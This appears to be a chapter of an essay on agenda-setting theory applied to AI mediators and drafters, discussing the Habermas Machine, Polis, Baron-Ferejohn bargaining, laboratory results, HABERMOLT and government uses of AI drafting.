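### How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement

AI systems that sort opinions or proposals face the same scarcity, because people can read only a few of the texts that a computer can produce or collect. The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, writes statements of common ground for people who disagree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped build it, describe how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*.

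1. Up to five participants each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate statements from these opinions. Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example, and the system can produce more or fewer.
3. A second model, called a reward model, predicts how much each participant would agree with each candidate. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each participant.
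4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. It then shows the participants the winner, or a few of the top candidates.
5. If the participants see several statements, they rank them, and the system combines these real rankings to choose the group's statement.
6. The participants write critiques of that statement. The system drafts revised candidates and goes through the same selection again.

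In the original experiments, participants finally chose between the first winning statement and the revised one. The whole process took about 15 minutes.

For the simulated election, the system can use the Schulze method, which compares every pair of candidates and picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there is a cycle, it compares the strength of the majorities that link the candidates. Candidates don't enter in sequence, so nobody can gain from the order of the votes. The system's power lies in filtering, because if it drafts 32 candidates and shows one, it drops 31 that nobody in the group has read.

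The builders ran an ablation analysis, which removes parts of a system to see how much each one contributes. They found that this filter, the simulated election, contributed more than any other part to producing statements that the groups strongly endorsed. Participants also preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

The ablation result is better evidence for the filter than the high endorsement alone. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a majority approves a budget of 200 when the fallback is 0, even though a majority would prefer 100 to 200. People who see a single statement may likewise endorse it without knowing of a better one. The ablation compares what groups thought of statements chosen with and without the election, and on average the election helped.

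However, it can only choose among the candidates that the language model drafts. The builders kept the model from offering exactly the same text twice, but they did nothing to make the candidates represent the range of views in the group. Tessler and colleagues accept that counting votes fairly is not enough if voters feel that none of the candidates represents them.

### When people submit the statements

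On Polis, an online platform for large consultations, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups participants who vote alike and finds statements with wide support. Organisers can screen submissions before participants vote on them. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis for an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. The organisers removed some submissions, such as duplicates and off-topic statements.

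Most people would want duplicate proposals removed, because fifty versions of the same idea waste everyone's time, but even removing duplicates takes judgement. "The AI should never give medical advice" and "The AI should never give medical advice without a warning" look almost the same, but the second is a compromise, and whoever merges them decides whether it gets a vote.

A moderator's decision is easier to challenge than the Habermas Machine's, because the person who wrote a statement can notice that it is missing and complain. When the Habermas Machine drops a candidate, no participant wrote it, so nobody knows what to ask for. But the Habermas Machine has at least estimated how the group would vote on each candidate, whereas a moderator who removes a statement before voting starts may not know how popular it would have been.

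Čopič and Katz's argument about competition also fits Polis better than the Habermas Machine. Polis participants who learn what the moderators accept can rewrite their statements accordingly, much as the health committee gave up its plan. The Habermas Machine's candidate statements all come from one model, with no rival proposers competing for a place.

### A wrong prediction that changes the winner

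An AI filter resembles a committee that blocks bills in that voters choose only among what gets through, and an honest count of their votes can't restore what the filter dropped. The filter may be harder to overrule, though. In Krehbiel's account, the majority knows that the committee is holding back a bill and can decide to take it back, but participants can't vote to recover a statement they have never seen.

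The Habermas Machine differs from Denzau and Mackay's gatekeeper in motive. The gatekeeper blocks a bill because she prefers the status quo to 50. The Habermas Machine has no ideal point in that sense, and it always shows the participants something, so it doesn't protect a status quo. Its reward model can still mispredict what people want.

In a hypothetical case, five residents discuss the parks budget, and the system drafts three statements, which favour a freeze, a modest increase and a large increase. It correctly predicts every resident's ranking except the third's. That resident wrote that parks need more money, provided that it doesn't come from the police, but the reward model's prediction reflects the support without the condition.

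| Resident | True ranking | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeze, modest, large | Freeze, modest, large |
| 2 | Freeze, modest, large | Freeze, modest, large |
| 3 | Modest, large, freeze | Large, modest, freeze |
| 4 | Large, modest, freeze | Large, modest, freeze |
| 5 | Large, modest, freeze | Large, modest, freeze |

By the true rankings, the modest increase beats each of the others 3–2, so it is the Condorcet winner. The reward model got 14 of its 15 pairwise comparisons right, but by its predicted rankings the large increase beats each of the others 3–2. The system therefore shows the residents the statement for a large increase, although three of the five would have preferred the modest one.

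The mistake matters because the third resident is in the middle. If the model had instead wrongly predicted that the fifth resident preferred the modest increase to the large one, the modest increase would still have won the simulated election, by 4–1 instead of 3–2. The model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often it picks the wrong winner, which depends on whether its errors fall on people whose votes could change the result.

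Showing the top two statements would have solved the problem here, because the modest increase comes second in the simulated election and the residents would have chosen it themselves. A longer shortlist gives people more chances to correct the predictions, but also more to read. The critiques help too, because the third resident can write that she supports only a modest increase, and the next set of candidates may reflect that. But she then has to supply the missing idea herself, much like a member who moves an amendment on the floor.

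If such errors were random, they would push some groups towards larger budgets and others towards smaller ones. A systematic error is more worrying. If the reward model regularly scores conditional support as full support, it will rank the bolder statement higher whenever people with conditional views could decide the outcome. Over many groups, an observer who saw only the winning statements couldn't tell whether they resulted from this error or from a gatekeeper who wanted higher spending.

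A committee that wants 70 would look for another way to get it if it were found out, but the model has no goal of its own that would make it resist correction. Developers can compare its predictions with the rankings participants actually give and retrain it. The model's error also doesn't consistently serve one goal. The same misreading that raises the parks budget could produce a harsher statement in a debate on prison sentences, if the people in the middle supported longer sentences only on certain conditions.

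The filter's designers may have their own aims, though. Tessler and colleagues note that a designer could give minorities more weight by changing the rule that combines the rankings. They consider this rule transparent because anyone can inspect it, whereas an error in the reward model is much harder to see. The system has already shown one bias that seems unintended. Its first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but after the critiques it gave minority views too much weight.

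Other errors could work against minorities. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language, and that training data from a very uniform group could make the reward model less accurate for everyone outside it. Those people could still rank the shortlisted statements like anyone else, but the predictions used to choose those statements would be less reliable for them.

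## Choosing the proposer at random

Most of the agenda setters considered so far keep their position from one proposal to the next. A group can end that advantage by drawing lots to choose each proposer. Political scientists call the choice of proposer "recognition", and the standard model of random recognition comes from Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989). In their model, every member has the same chance of being chosen, but the member who is chosen still does much better than anyone else.

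### Dividing a grant by lot

Suppose five council members have to divide a 10 million grant among their districts. One member, drawn at random, proposes a division, and the council votes on it without amendments (a "closed rule"). The division takes effect if at least three members, including the proposer, vote for it. Otherwise nobody gets any money yet, and the council draws again and may pick the same member. Members may value money less if it arrives later, so the model uses a discount factor $\delta$, which makes a million received one round later worth $\delta$ million now.

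Let the number of members $n$ be odd, and call the whole sum 1. Baron and Ferejohn look for a stationary equilibrium, in which members behave the same way whenever they face the same situation, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Before a fresh draw, all members are in the same position, so each expects $1/n$. If the current proposal fails, that prospect is worth $\delta/n$ today. A member therefore accepts any offer of at least $\delta/n$. The proposer needs $(n-1)/2$ votes besides her own, so she pays that price to just enough members and offers the others nothing. She keeps

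$$1 - \frac{\delta(n-1)}{2n} .$$

With five members and no discounting for delay ($\delta = 1$), the proposer keeps 60% of the money. If there is 10 million to divide, the proposer gets 6 million, two partners get 2 million each, and the other two members get nothing. Before the draw, each member has a one in five chance of 6 million and a two in five chance of 2 million, which averages 2 million. The lottery therefore gives every member the same chances, but whoever is drawn still has the proposer's advantage.

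That advantage hardly shrinks in a large chamber. With 101 members, the proposer keeps 50.5% and each of her 50 partners gets about 1%. If members lose from delay, her share is larger, because her partners have more to lose by refusing. If $\delta$ is 0.8, a proposer on the five-member council keeps 68%.

The proposer's partners get a share only because they might win the next draw. If there were just one round, she could offer them next to nothing. In the earlier grant example, the permanent setter took all 12 million in three rounds because no other member could ever propose, so a lottery does limit how much the proposer can take.

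### From money to policy

In 2000 Jeffrey Banks and John Duggan extended the model from dividing money to choosing a point in a policy space. On a single issue, the lottery works well if members lose little by waiting, because the outcome is then close to the median whoever proposes. A proposal away from the median can't win without the median member's vote, and she can turn down anything far from her ideal point.

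The draw matters more with two issues. In one example, three members' ideal points for police and parks form an equilateral triangle with sides of 6 million. Each member wants to minimize the average squared distance between the policy and her ideal point, and barely minds waiting. In one stationary equilibrium, the proposer picks one of the other two members at random and offers a policy on the line between her own ideal point and that member's.

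| Member | Distance from the policy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 2.0 | 4 |
| Partner | 4.0 | 16 |
| Third member | 5.3 | 28 |

Each member can expect a squared distance of 16 from a fresh draw, the average of the three squared distances. The partner is already at 16, so she gains nothing by refusing. At the centre of the triangle, every member's squared distance would be 12. All three would therefore agree to the centre before the draw, but whoever won the draw would not propose it.

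### When other members can amend

Baron and Ferejohn also study an open rule, which lets members amend a proposal before the final vote. After the first proposal, a new draw picks another member, who can either second the proposal, which brings it to a vote, or offer a different division. If she offers an amendment, the council chooses between the two, and in the next round another draw picks someone to second or amend the winner. Each amendment delays the final vote by a round.

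Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, give the model's predictions for five people dividing $25 when $\delta$ is 0.8.

| | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | $17 | $13 |
| Each of two partners | $4 | $6 |
| Each of the other two | $0 | $0 |
| Chance of agreement in the first round | 100% | 50% |

The proposer must pay partners more under the open rule because a partner who wins the second draw could replace the proposal with her own. Having a proposal on the table is worth about $7.50 on average, allowing for the chance that someone amends it, and a round of delay reduces that to about $6. The proposer could offer each of the other four $6 and be sure of a vote, but she would keep only $1. She does better to pay two of them and accept an even chance that the draw picks one of the other two, who will amend the proposal.

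The delay shrinks the $25 to about $20.80 on average by the time the group agrees, so before the first proposer is drawn, each member expects about $4.17 instead of $5. Amendments make the winning division less unequal but lower every member's expected payoff.

Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, argue that the open rule works less well than Baron and Ferejohn thought. A member who would amend a proposal if she had the chance might still vote for it to avoid further delay, whereas Baron and Ferejohn assume she would vote against it. A proposer therefore needs a majority willing to vote for her proposal, but only the member who wins the second draw has to like it enough to second it. She may make generous offers to a small minority and hope that the draw picks one of them. In Britz and Gersbach's model, delays tend to be longer and divisions less equal than Baron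 and Ferejohn predicted, and in some cases every member would expect, before the first draw, to do better under a closed rule.

Small groups suffer less from this. Britz and Gersbach suggest that a large legislature could let a small, representative committee divide the money under an open rule, then vote on the result without amendments. This would keep the benefits of amendment, but the committee would be making the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the outcome would depend heavily on how representative the committee was.

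### How much proposers take in the laboratory

Frechette and colleagues tested both rules on students in Pittsburgh, who played up to 15 rounds of elections in groups of five. The students got new identity numbers before each election, which made it hard to build a reputation.

| Rule | Predicted amount for the proposer | Average in proposals that passed | Next-highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | $17 | $8.30 | $6.62 |
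| Open | $13 | $6.21 | $5.47 |

As the theory predicts, proposers took more than anyone else under both rules, and they took more under the closed rule than under the open one. But they took only about half the predicted amount.

The open rule also protected the worst-off members better than predicted. In the last five elections, 65% of closed-rule proposals gave the two worst-off members $2 or less between them, compared with 4% of open-rule proposals. Because open-rule proposers left fewer members with a reason to amend, only about a quarter of all open-rule elections went beyond the first round, rather than the predicted half.

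How people voted is part of the explanation. Under the closed rule, an offer of $4 should be enough to win a vote. In the experiment, members rejected every first-round offer below $4 and accepted nearly every offer of at least $5, which is an equal share of the $25. They seem to have judged offers by whether they were being treated fairly, without working out what they could expect from another draw.

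A second experiment tested whether more practice would bring proposers closer to $17. Each group held 25 elections under the closed rule and included a graduate student who followed a computer program that made increasingly greedy proposals. In the last three elections, proposers claimed $12.05 on average. Three of the program's proposals were at or near the predicted division, and no partner voted for them. But the group accepted all three of its proposals that gave the proposer $15 and two partners $5 each. None of the other students proposed that division. So the voters' idea of a fair share seems to account for the last $2 of the gap, and the proposers' caution for the rest.

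Later experiments found similar gaps. *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) pooled data from comparable closed-rule experiments published up to 2018. The table shows average first-round claims once players had some experience.

| Group | $\delta$ | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members | 1 | 67% | 52% |
| 5 members | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 members | 0.8 | 68% | 42% |
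| 7 members (one study) | 0.5 | 78% | 26% |
| 3 members, with messages | 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 5 members, with messages | 0.8 | 68% | 56% |

Making delay more costly was predicted to increase the proposer's share, but it had no significant effect. Other predictions were more accurate. About 62% of proposals paid only as many members as the proposer needed to win the vote, and 85% of groups agreed in the first round.

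The last two rows give reason not to rely on conversation to restrain a proposer. In the earlier flying-club example, talking would have helped a member see through the agenda. But when people divide money, they compete for a place in the winning coalition. The chat records show proposers playing voters off against each other, and voters asking for other members to get nothing.

Baranski and Morton also found that players hold grudges. In groups of five, members who had voted down a proposal then offered its author 11% of the money on average, and offered the other members 17%. This gives a proposer a reason to be careful, since she can expect a smaller offer in the next round if her proposal fails. But it probably doesn't fully explain why proposers claimed only about 40%. After a failed proposal, the members who hadn't made it could expect about 21% each, so a proposer could pay two partners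 that much and still keep 58%.

The grudges are a bigger problem for the assumption that members ignore the past. Without this assumption, the model has no single prediction, because patient members who can punish and reward each other could sustain any division. The working paper finds "little support for the theory" in its estimates of the proposer's share, but the published version, *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021), describes the outcomes as qualitatively in line with the equilibrium. Both descriptions are fair, since the first concerns the size of the proposer's advantage and the second its direction.

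### Knowing who comes next

Choosing the proposer at random restrains the current proposer only while the other members might be chosen next. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2019) shows that if a proposal needs $q$ votes, fewer than the whole group, and members can always rule out at least $q$ people in advance as the next proposer, then the first proposer keeps everything in every stationary equilibrium.

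Suppose the five-member council draws the next proposer in advance and publishes the name. Member 1 is proposing now, and everyone knows that member 2 is next. Members 3, 4 and 5 can't propose in the next round, so they can only hope for an offer from member 2. But member 2 will be in the same strong position as member 1, because the council will have published another name by then. Members 3, 4 and 5 therefore have little to gain by waiting, and member 1 needs only two of their votes.

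The proof for majority rule makes this precise. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest share that any proposer keeps. The current proposer can find $(n-1)/2$ others who will certainly not propose next. The next proposer will keep at least $\lambda$, so together these members can expect at most $1-\lambda$, which is worth $\delta(1-\lambda)$ today. The current proposer can buy their votes for that amount and keep the rest. Since this is true of every proposer,

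$$\lambda \geq 1 - \delta(1-\lambda), \quad \text{so} \quad (1-\delta)\lambda \geq 1-\delta .$$

If delay has any cost at all, $\delta$ is below 1 and $\lambda$ must be 1.

Weaker predictions also help the proposer. The next table applies Ali and colleagues' formula to five members, assuming that they lose almost nothing by waiting and that everyone who could still be the next proposer has an equal chance.

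| Members known not to be next | First proposer's average share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 100% |

A fixed rotation, which many people would consider as fair as a lottery, gives the first proposer everything because it is completely predictable. A legislative calendar can have the same effect. So can choosing the next chair early, if everyone knows which few allies the chair will call on. Near-certainty about who will propose next is enough if members value delayed payoffs sufficiently less. If $\delta$ is 0.8 and each of the $q$ unlikely members has at most a 1% chance of being next, the proposer gives no other member more than about 4%.

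An open rule, which lets members amend proposals, doesn't solve the problem if members know who will have the next chance to amend, because the first proposer needs to satisfy only that person. In a group of five patient members, those two take about half each and the other three get nothing. Ali and colleagues propose holding a vote only after all the other members have had a chance to amend and declined. With patient members, this leads to nearly equal shares. But it fails if the rules allow only small changes to the original proposal, as rules that require amendments to stay on the subject may do.

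The theorem assumes that members get nothing if talks fail for good, but Ali and colleagues find much the same result when a default division gives each member something. They also point out that, given this result, publishing the order of proposers concentrates power, while keeping procedures obscure invites corruption. A council could probably avoid both problems by publishing how the draw works and drawing each new proposer in public only after the previous proposal has failed.

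Real proposers are unlikely to get everything, because people who turn down $3 out of $25 would probably also vote against a proposal that gives them nothing. A proposer also has to recognise which members are in a weak position. *Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2019) found that laboratory subjects could do this in simple settings, but less clearly in complicated ones. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding what makes a proposer stronger than for predicting the size of her share.

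### Several drafters from one model

None of these papers discusses AI, but their reasoning suggests a limit on what a lottery among AI drafters could achieve. Suppose the five-member council uses AI systems to draft proposals for dividing its grant and draws one system at random for each proposal. If each system tries to get as much as possible for a different district, the game is Baron and Ferejohn's, and the district favoured by the system drawn gets 60%.

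Now suppose that the five systems are copies of one model and all favour the same district. The members know that the next proposal will favour that district, whichever copy drafts it. Since no draw can help the other four members, they are in the same position as the members whom Ali and colleagues' calendar rules out. The first draft can therefore give the favoured district everything, just as a single permanent setter could.

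A small extension of the model covers cases in between. After a failed vote, let there be a chance $c$ that the next draft comes from a copy of the last drafter. Otherwise the council draws afresh from five systems that each favour a different district. Let $w$ be the share that a member from an unfavoured district can expect if the current proposal fails, and ignore the cost of delay. If a copy drafts next, she has an even chance of being one of the two partners, who each get $w$. If the council draws afresh, she expects a fifth. Therefore

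$$w = \frac{c\,w}{2} + \frac{1-c}{5}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad w = \frac{2(1-c)}{5(2-c)} .$$

The favoured district keeps $1-2w$.

| Chance that the next drafter is a copy | Favoured district's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 100% | 100% |

This calculation depends on whether the drafts favour the same people. If each member instructs her own copy of one model, the copies can draft for five different districts, and the lottery works as it would with human proposers. The copies may still share tendencies on points the instructions leave open. If the model tends to underestimate the cost of road repairs, all five drafts will probably set aside too little for them.

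Using models from different companies might not prevent this, since models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. The council would learn more by giving every system the same brief and comparing the drafts. It should also check who writes the amendments. An open rule gives the excluded members a chance to replace a bad proposal, but if they use copies of the model that drafted it to write the replacement, the new version may have the same faults.

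## Whether an AI agenda setter meets the theorems' conditions

An AI system could decide what a council adopts, without miscounting a vote or misleading anyone, if six conditions were all met. The table lists each condition and the evidence on it for the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The decision has several dimensions and no Condorcet winner | Expected from theory for most budgets, but rarely checked in real bodies |
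| Only the AI makes proposals | Documented in a research system, not in a government |
| The AI knows how members would vote | Partly documented; predictions for individuals can be poor |
| It can find a winning sequence of proposals | The separate steps are documented, the whole is conjecture |
| It has enough rounds, and members vote sincerely or it can adapt its proposals | Plausible for discussions among AI agents, conjecture for human bodies |
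| Something makes it favour some outcomes | Documented |

If all six conditions hold, the AI picks the outcome, even though members vote freely and the clerk counts every vote correctly. If any condition fails, so does the argument, but the AI may keep some of its power. For example, a gatekeeper needs no majority cycle, and an official who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer needs only one round.

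### Vague texts and exact budgets

Whether a group has a Condorcet winner depends partly on the kind of proposal it is considering. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that each interview one person and then speak for that person in a group discussion. Another AI, the Policy Writer, turns the discussion into a policy and revises it as the agents respond. In 1,000 trial discussions, agents speaking for simulated people drew up rules for swarms of AI agents. The simulated people were so easy to satisfy that the Policy Writer ended every discussion as early as it could.

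The researchers then asked the agents to divide a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Outcomes varied more and carried a greater risk of dissatisfaction, because more money for one priority meant less for another.

The first experiment doesn't show that AI drafting removes conflict. A rule that people must approve a swarm's high-stakes actions can please everybody because it leaves "high-stakes" undefined. Whoever defines the term later may run into the disagreement that the wording avoided. Simulated people may also be easier to please than real ones.

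The budget is much closer to the setting of the chaos theorems. Four shares that add up to 100% leave three to choose freely, so the policy space has three dimensions. If an odd number of people each prefer splits nearer to their own, every split can almost always be beaten by some other split. Anthis and colleagues measured how close the final budgets came to each person's wishes, not which budgets would beat which, so the cycle is inferred from theory. An AI that can draft any split of a budget will probably find something to exploit. An AI that can only reorder a short list of options probably won't, because all the short lists in Bredereck and colleagues' real-world data had a Condorcet winner.

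### Who drafts, and who else may

In the experiments by Anthis and colleagues, the agents can argue for changes, but only the Policy Writer writes the text. The Policy Writer is closer to the theorems' sole proposer than any other system discussed here.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website with the opposite design. Each user has an AI agent that stores the user's views and takes part in discussions when the user is away. Any agent can add a statement of its own if it judges that an important position is missing. All the agents then rank the statements, and the site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses.

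Open proposals do less good if the proposers sound alike. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with higher scores for closer texts. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though the comparison is rough because only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747. This suggests that the problem with several drafters from one model may also arise with drafters from different models.

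The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan of any government. In 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run an AI system that, according to the Dubai Media Office, would speed up the legislative process by up to 70%. The government's site, UAE Legislation, describes the system as covering the drafting, development and implementation of regulations. A white paper followed in January 2026. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a live digital copy of the country's regulatory system that would propose amendments to the law, with people deciding at every critical point. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, people would also set the limits within which the AI drafts, and its drafts would be reviewed.

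The system was still in development in November 2026. According to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said the government hoped to open it to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. The system would look for gaps in the law and propose drafts, which specialists would review.

On this description, the AI would not be the only proposer. Specialists can change its drafts, and neither WAM nor Al Bayan mentions any limit on officials writing their own. The speed target could weaken that protection. If 70% faster means 70% less time, a law that now takes ten months would take three, and a reviewer in a hurry is more likely to approve or reject a draft than to rewrite it. The AI's draft would then be close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The AI would also have some of a gatekeeper's power, since a problem it doesn't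 identify as a gap may never get a draft.

American agencies also use AI to sort material. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI helps the Department of Transportation digest the tens of thousands of comments it receives on complex rules. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

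A court case from May 2026 shows how little a human reviewer may add. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It flagged a whaling museum that had promised an inclusive experience. The team adopted all of the chatbot's answers and ended more than 1,400 grants.

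The officials in this case had full authority to overrule an AI filter but didn't do so. The case isn't an example of agenda control, because no collective body voted on those grants. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. The court rejected this, pointing out that the team had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

### Predicting how people would vote

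McKelvey's agenda setter knows every voter's preferences. Language models have to infer them, and in one recent test they inferred them poorly. *Training AI To Govern For Us* (Poets&Quants for Execs) describes a Stanford class in which 30 students voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing what the survey was for. Each student then spent a class session explaining his or her views to an AI agent. The agent stored what it learned in a file and used it to predict the student's ten votes.

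On average, the agents predicted 62% of the votes correctly, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. If the class leaned one way on most proposals, a program that always guessed the majority's side would also have beaten 50%, without any information about individuals. Two agents predicted all ten votes correctly. One belonged to a student who had asked for questions that would be hard for her, and the other to a student who had told the agent to challenge his answers. With so few students, we can't tell whether their methods would work again.

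A study from Brazil used a stronger baseline. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, took 67 policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between random pairs of policies and reported their age, sex, location and political orientation. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on some of these choices and tested them on the rest. The baseline, a "bundle rule", assumed that people on the left always preferred Lula's proposals and people on the right always preferred Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate than the rule, so they had learned something about the volunteers beyond party loyalty.

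This test is closer to what an agenda setter needs, because each prediction concerns a choice between two policies. The work first appeared in 2024, and the six models are small and old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may well do better.

Gudiño-Rosero also found that the models' predictions improved estimates of what all the participants wanted. An agenda setter may not need to do well on individuals if mistakes about different people cancel out. Suppose a share $s$ of voters prefers one policy to another, and each prediction is right with probability $p$, whichever side the voter is on. The expected share that the AI predicts for the first policy, $\hat{s}$, then satisfies

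$$\hat{s} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2p-1)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $p = 0.62$, the predicted lead is only 24% of the real one, but the same side is ahead, which is enough to identify the winner in a large enough group. The table assumes that the AI's mistakes about different voters are independent.

| Voters | Real result | Chance that the AI predicts the right winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2–1 | 56% |
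| 1,001 | 551–450 | 78% |
| 1,001 | 601–400 | 94% |
| 10,001 | 5,501–4,500 | 99% |

This weakens the warning, because chaos is easiest to exploit in small groups. A three-member council can have a large yolk, but an AI with the Stanford agents' accuracy could hardly predict any one member's vote. It could predict the vote of a large electorate much better, but a setter has little room to steer the outcome when a large electorate has a good spread of opinion.

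An AI in a real council would have other evidence, though, because members publicly explain what they want and their past votes are on record. On the other hand, it is optimistic to assume that the AI's mistakes are independent. If a model makes the same mistake about everyone who gives conditional support, a larger electorate won't help.

### Options that nobody submitted

Voting theory usually starts from a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead treats every possible statement on a topic as a candidate and uses a language model to search among them. The model performs two kinds of query. In a discriminative query, it predicts how satisfied a given person would be with a given statement, including one nobody has seen before. In a generative query, it writes a new statement for a group of people $S$, choosing the one that maximises the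 $r$-th highest satisfaction in the group.

The number $r$ matters a great deal. In the council example, members A, B and C want changes of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) to the police and parks budgets, in millions. Each member is less satisfied the farther the outcome is from the change they want.

| $r$ | Whose satisfaction the query maximises | Budget it selects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most satisfied member's | Any one member's ideal point |
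| 2 | The second most satisfied member's | (2, 0) or (0, 2) |
| 3 | The least satisfied member's | (2, 2) |

Several budgets tie in the first two rows, and the definition allows the query to return any of them. B and C disagree only about whether to choose (2, 0) or (0, 2).

Fish and colleagues use these queries to build a short list of statements that represents a population. To represent 100 people with five statements, they first ask for the statement that makes the 20th most satisfied person as satisfied as possible. They assign it to the 20 people who like it best, then repeat this with the remaining people. If the queries work perfectly, the list meets a standard called balanced justified representation. This means that for any group of 20 people, no possible statement would bring all of them up to some level of satisfaction that their assigned statements leave all of them below.

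Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, proved that an approximate version of the guarantee still holds when queries return inaccurate answers, as real ones do, and that it weakens gradually as the errors grow. Their version also limits the total length of the list, so that a group's share of the words matches its share of the population. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, a list that gave both views equal space would mislead its readers. They also built a system called PROSE, which did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality when tested on drug reviews and on opinions about improving a city.

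In the abortion policy trial described earlier, 99 out of 100 people felt well represented. But the guarantee applies to a list of statements in which different groups can recognise their own views. If a council had to adopt one of the five statements, it would still need a way to choose, and the statements could form a majority cycle.

An agenda setter could use the same two operations. She would have the model write, say, 100 amendments to the current policy and predict how each member would vote on each amendment. She would discard those without a majority and propose whichever of the rest she liked best. That proposal is the favourite improvement in the proof by Ali and colleagues, and she could repeat the process after every vote. For a council of nine, each round would take 900 predictions, which is little work for a computer. None of the systems described here carries out the complete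 sequence, so it is conjecture, though each step resembles something that researchers have already built.

The agents in the Stanford class were poor strategists. In a second exercise, they could pay one another for votes on three proposals, and they often paid agents that already agreed with them. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what stronger systems could do. An agenda setter also wouldn't need the language model to plan, because ordinary software can compare the predictions and pick the next proposal.

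### Many rounds, and control over the last one

Fatigue limits how many rounds of amendments people will vote on. AI agents may not get tired, so that limit could largely disappear if they vote on people's behalf. Andy Hall, who teaches the Stanford class, had earlier let a group of AI agents write a constitution for themselves while dividing a fixed pool of tokens. Over 12 sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents spent nearly all their debating time on procedure. In some comments, they worried about loopholes they could no longer track.

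The Policy Writer can also adapt, since it revises its draft after hearing the agents' replies. In theory, an agenda setter that can adapt can defeat even members who look ahead. But the Policy Writer's proposals don't go through a series of majority votes, so the theorem on real-time agenda control doesn't apply directly.

HABERMOLT uses the Schulze method, which leaves no order of votes for a setter to exploit. It also has no rounds or automatic deadline, so a setter can't count on making the last offer, which is what gives the setter power in Ali and colleagues' model. But whoever creates a discussion may close it, and the leading statement can change whenever someone adds a new one.

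Until an agent has considered a new statement, the site provisionally places it at the median of that agent's existing ranking. Suppose three agents' preferences over how to divide a surplus form the usual majority cycle, and a new statement arrives. We can set aside the agent that wrote it.

| Agent | Ranking if the newcomer goes just above the middle option | Ranking if it goes just below |
|---|---|---|
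| 1 | Police, **new**, roads, tax cut | Police, roads, **new**, tax cut |
| 2 | Roads, **new**, tax cut, police | Roads, tax cut, **new**, police |
| 3 | Tax cut, **new**, police, roads | Tax cut, police, **new**, roads |

Before any of the three agents has read the new statement, it beats each of the others 2–1 in the middle column and loses to each of them 2–1 in the right-hand column. The agents can correct this at their next visit, so it matters only if someone closes the discussion first. Low and colleagues describe the median as an unbiased starting position, and it is a sensible choice for a single agent. But when the agents' rankings form a cycle, the choice between two equally reasonable readings of "median" can decide the winner.

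### Goals that favour an outcome without naming it

An AI agenda setter could steer a council without having a hidden aim, because any rule for choosing the next proposal favours some results over others. Suppose the council of A, B and C starts from a plan to add 1 million to each budget. Its members might consider the following four goals neutral.

| The AI's goal | Final budget | Votes needed |
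|---|---|---|
| Finish as quickly as possible | (1, 1) | None |
| Settle each budget line separately | (0, 0) | Two |
| Minimise the average squared distance from members' wishes | (1.33, 1.33) | One |
| Do the best for the least satisfied member | (2, 2) | One |

A majority approves every change, and total spending rises by between 0 and 4 million. None of the goals mentions A, but the second gives her exactly what she wants. A developer who rewards an AI for short meetings therefore affects the parks budget, even without knowing that it exists.

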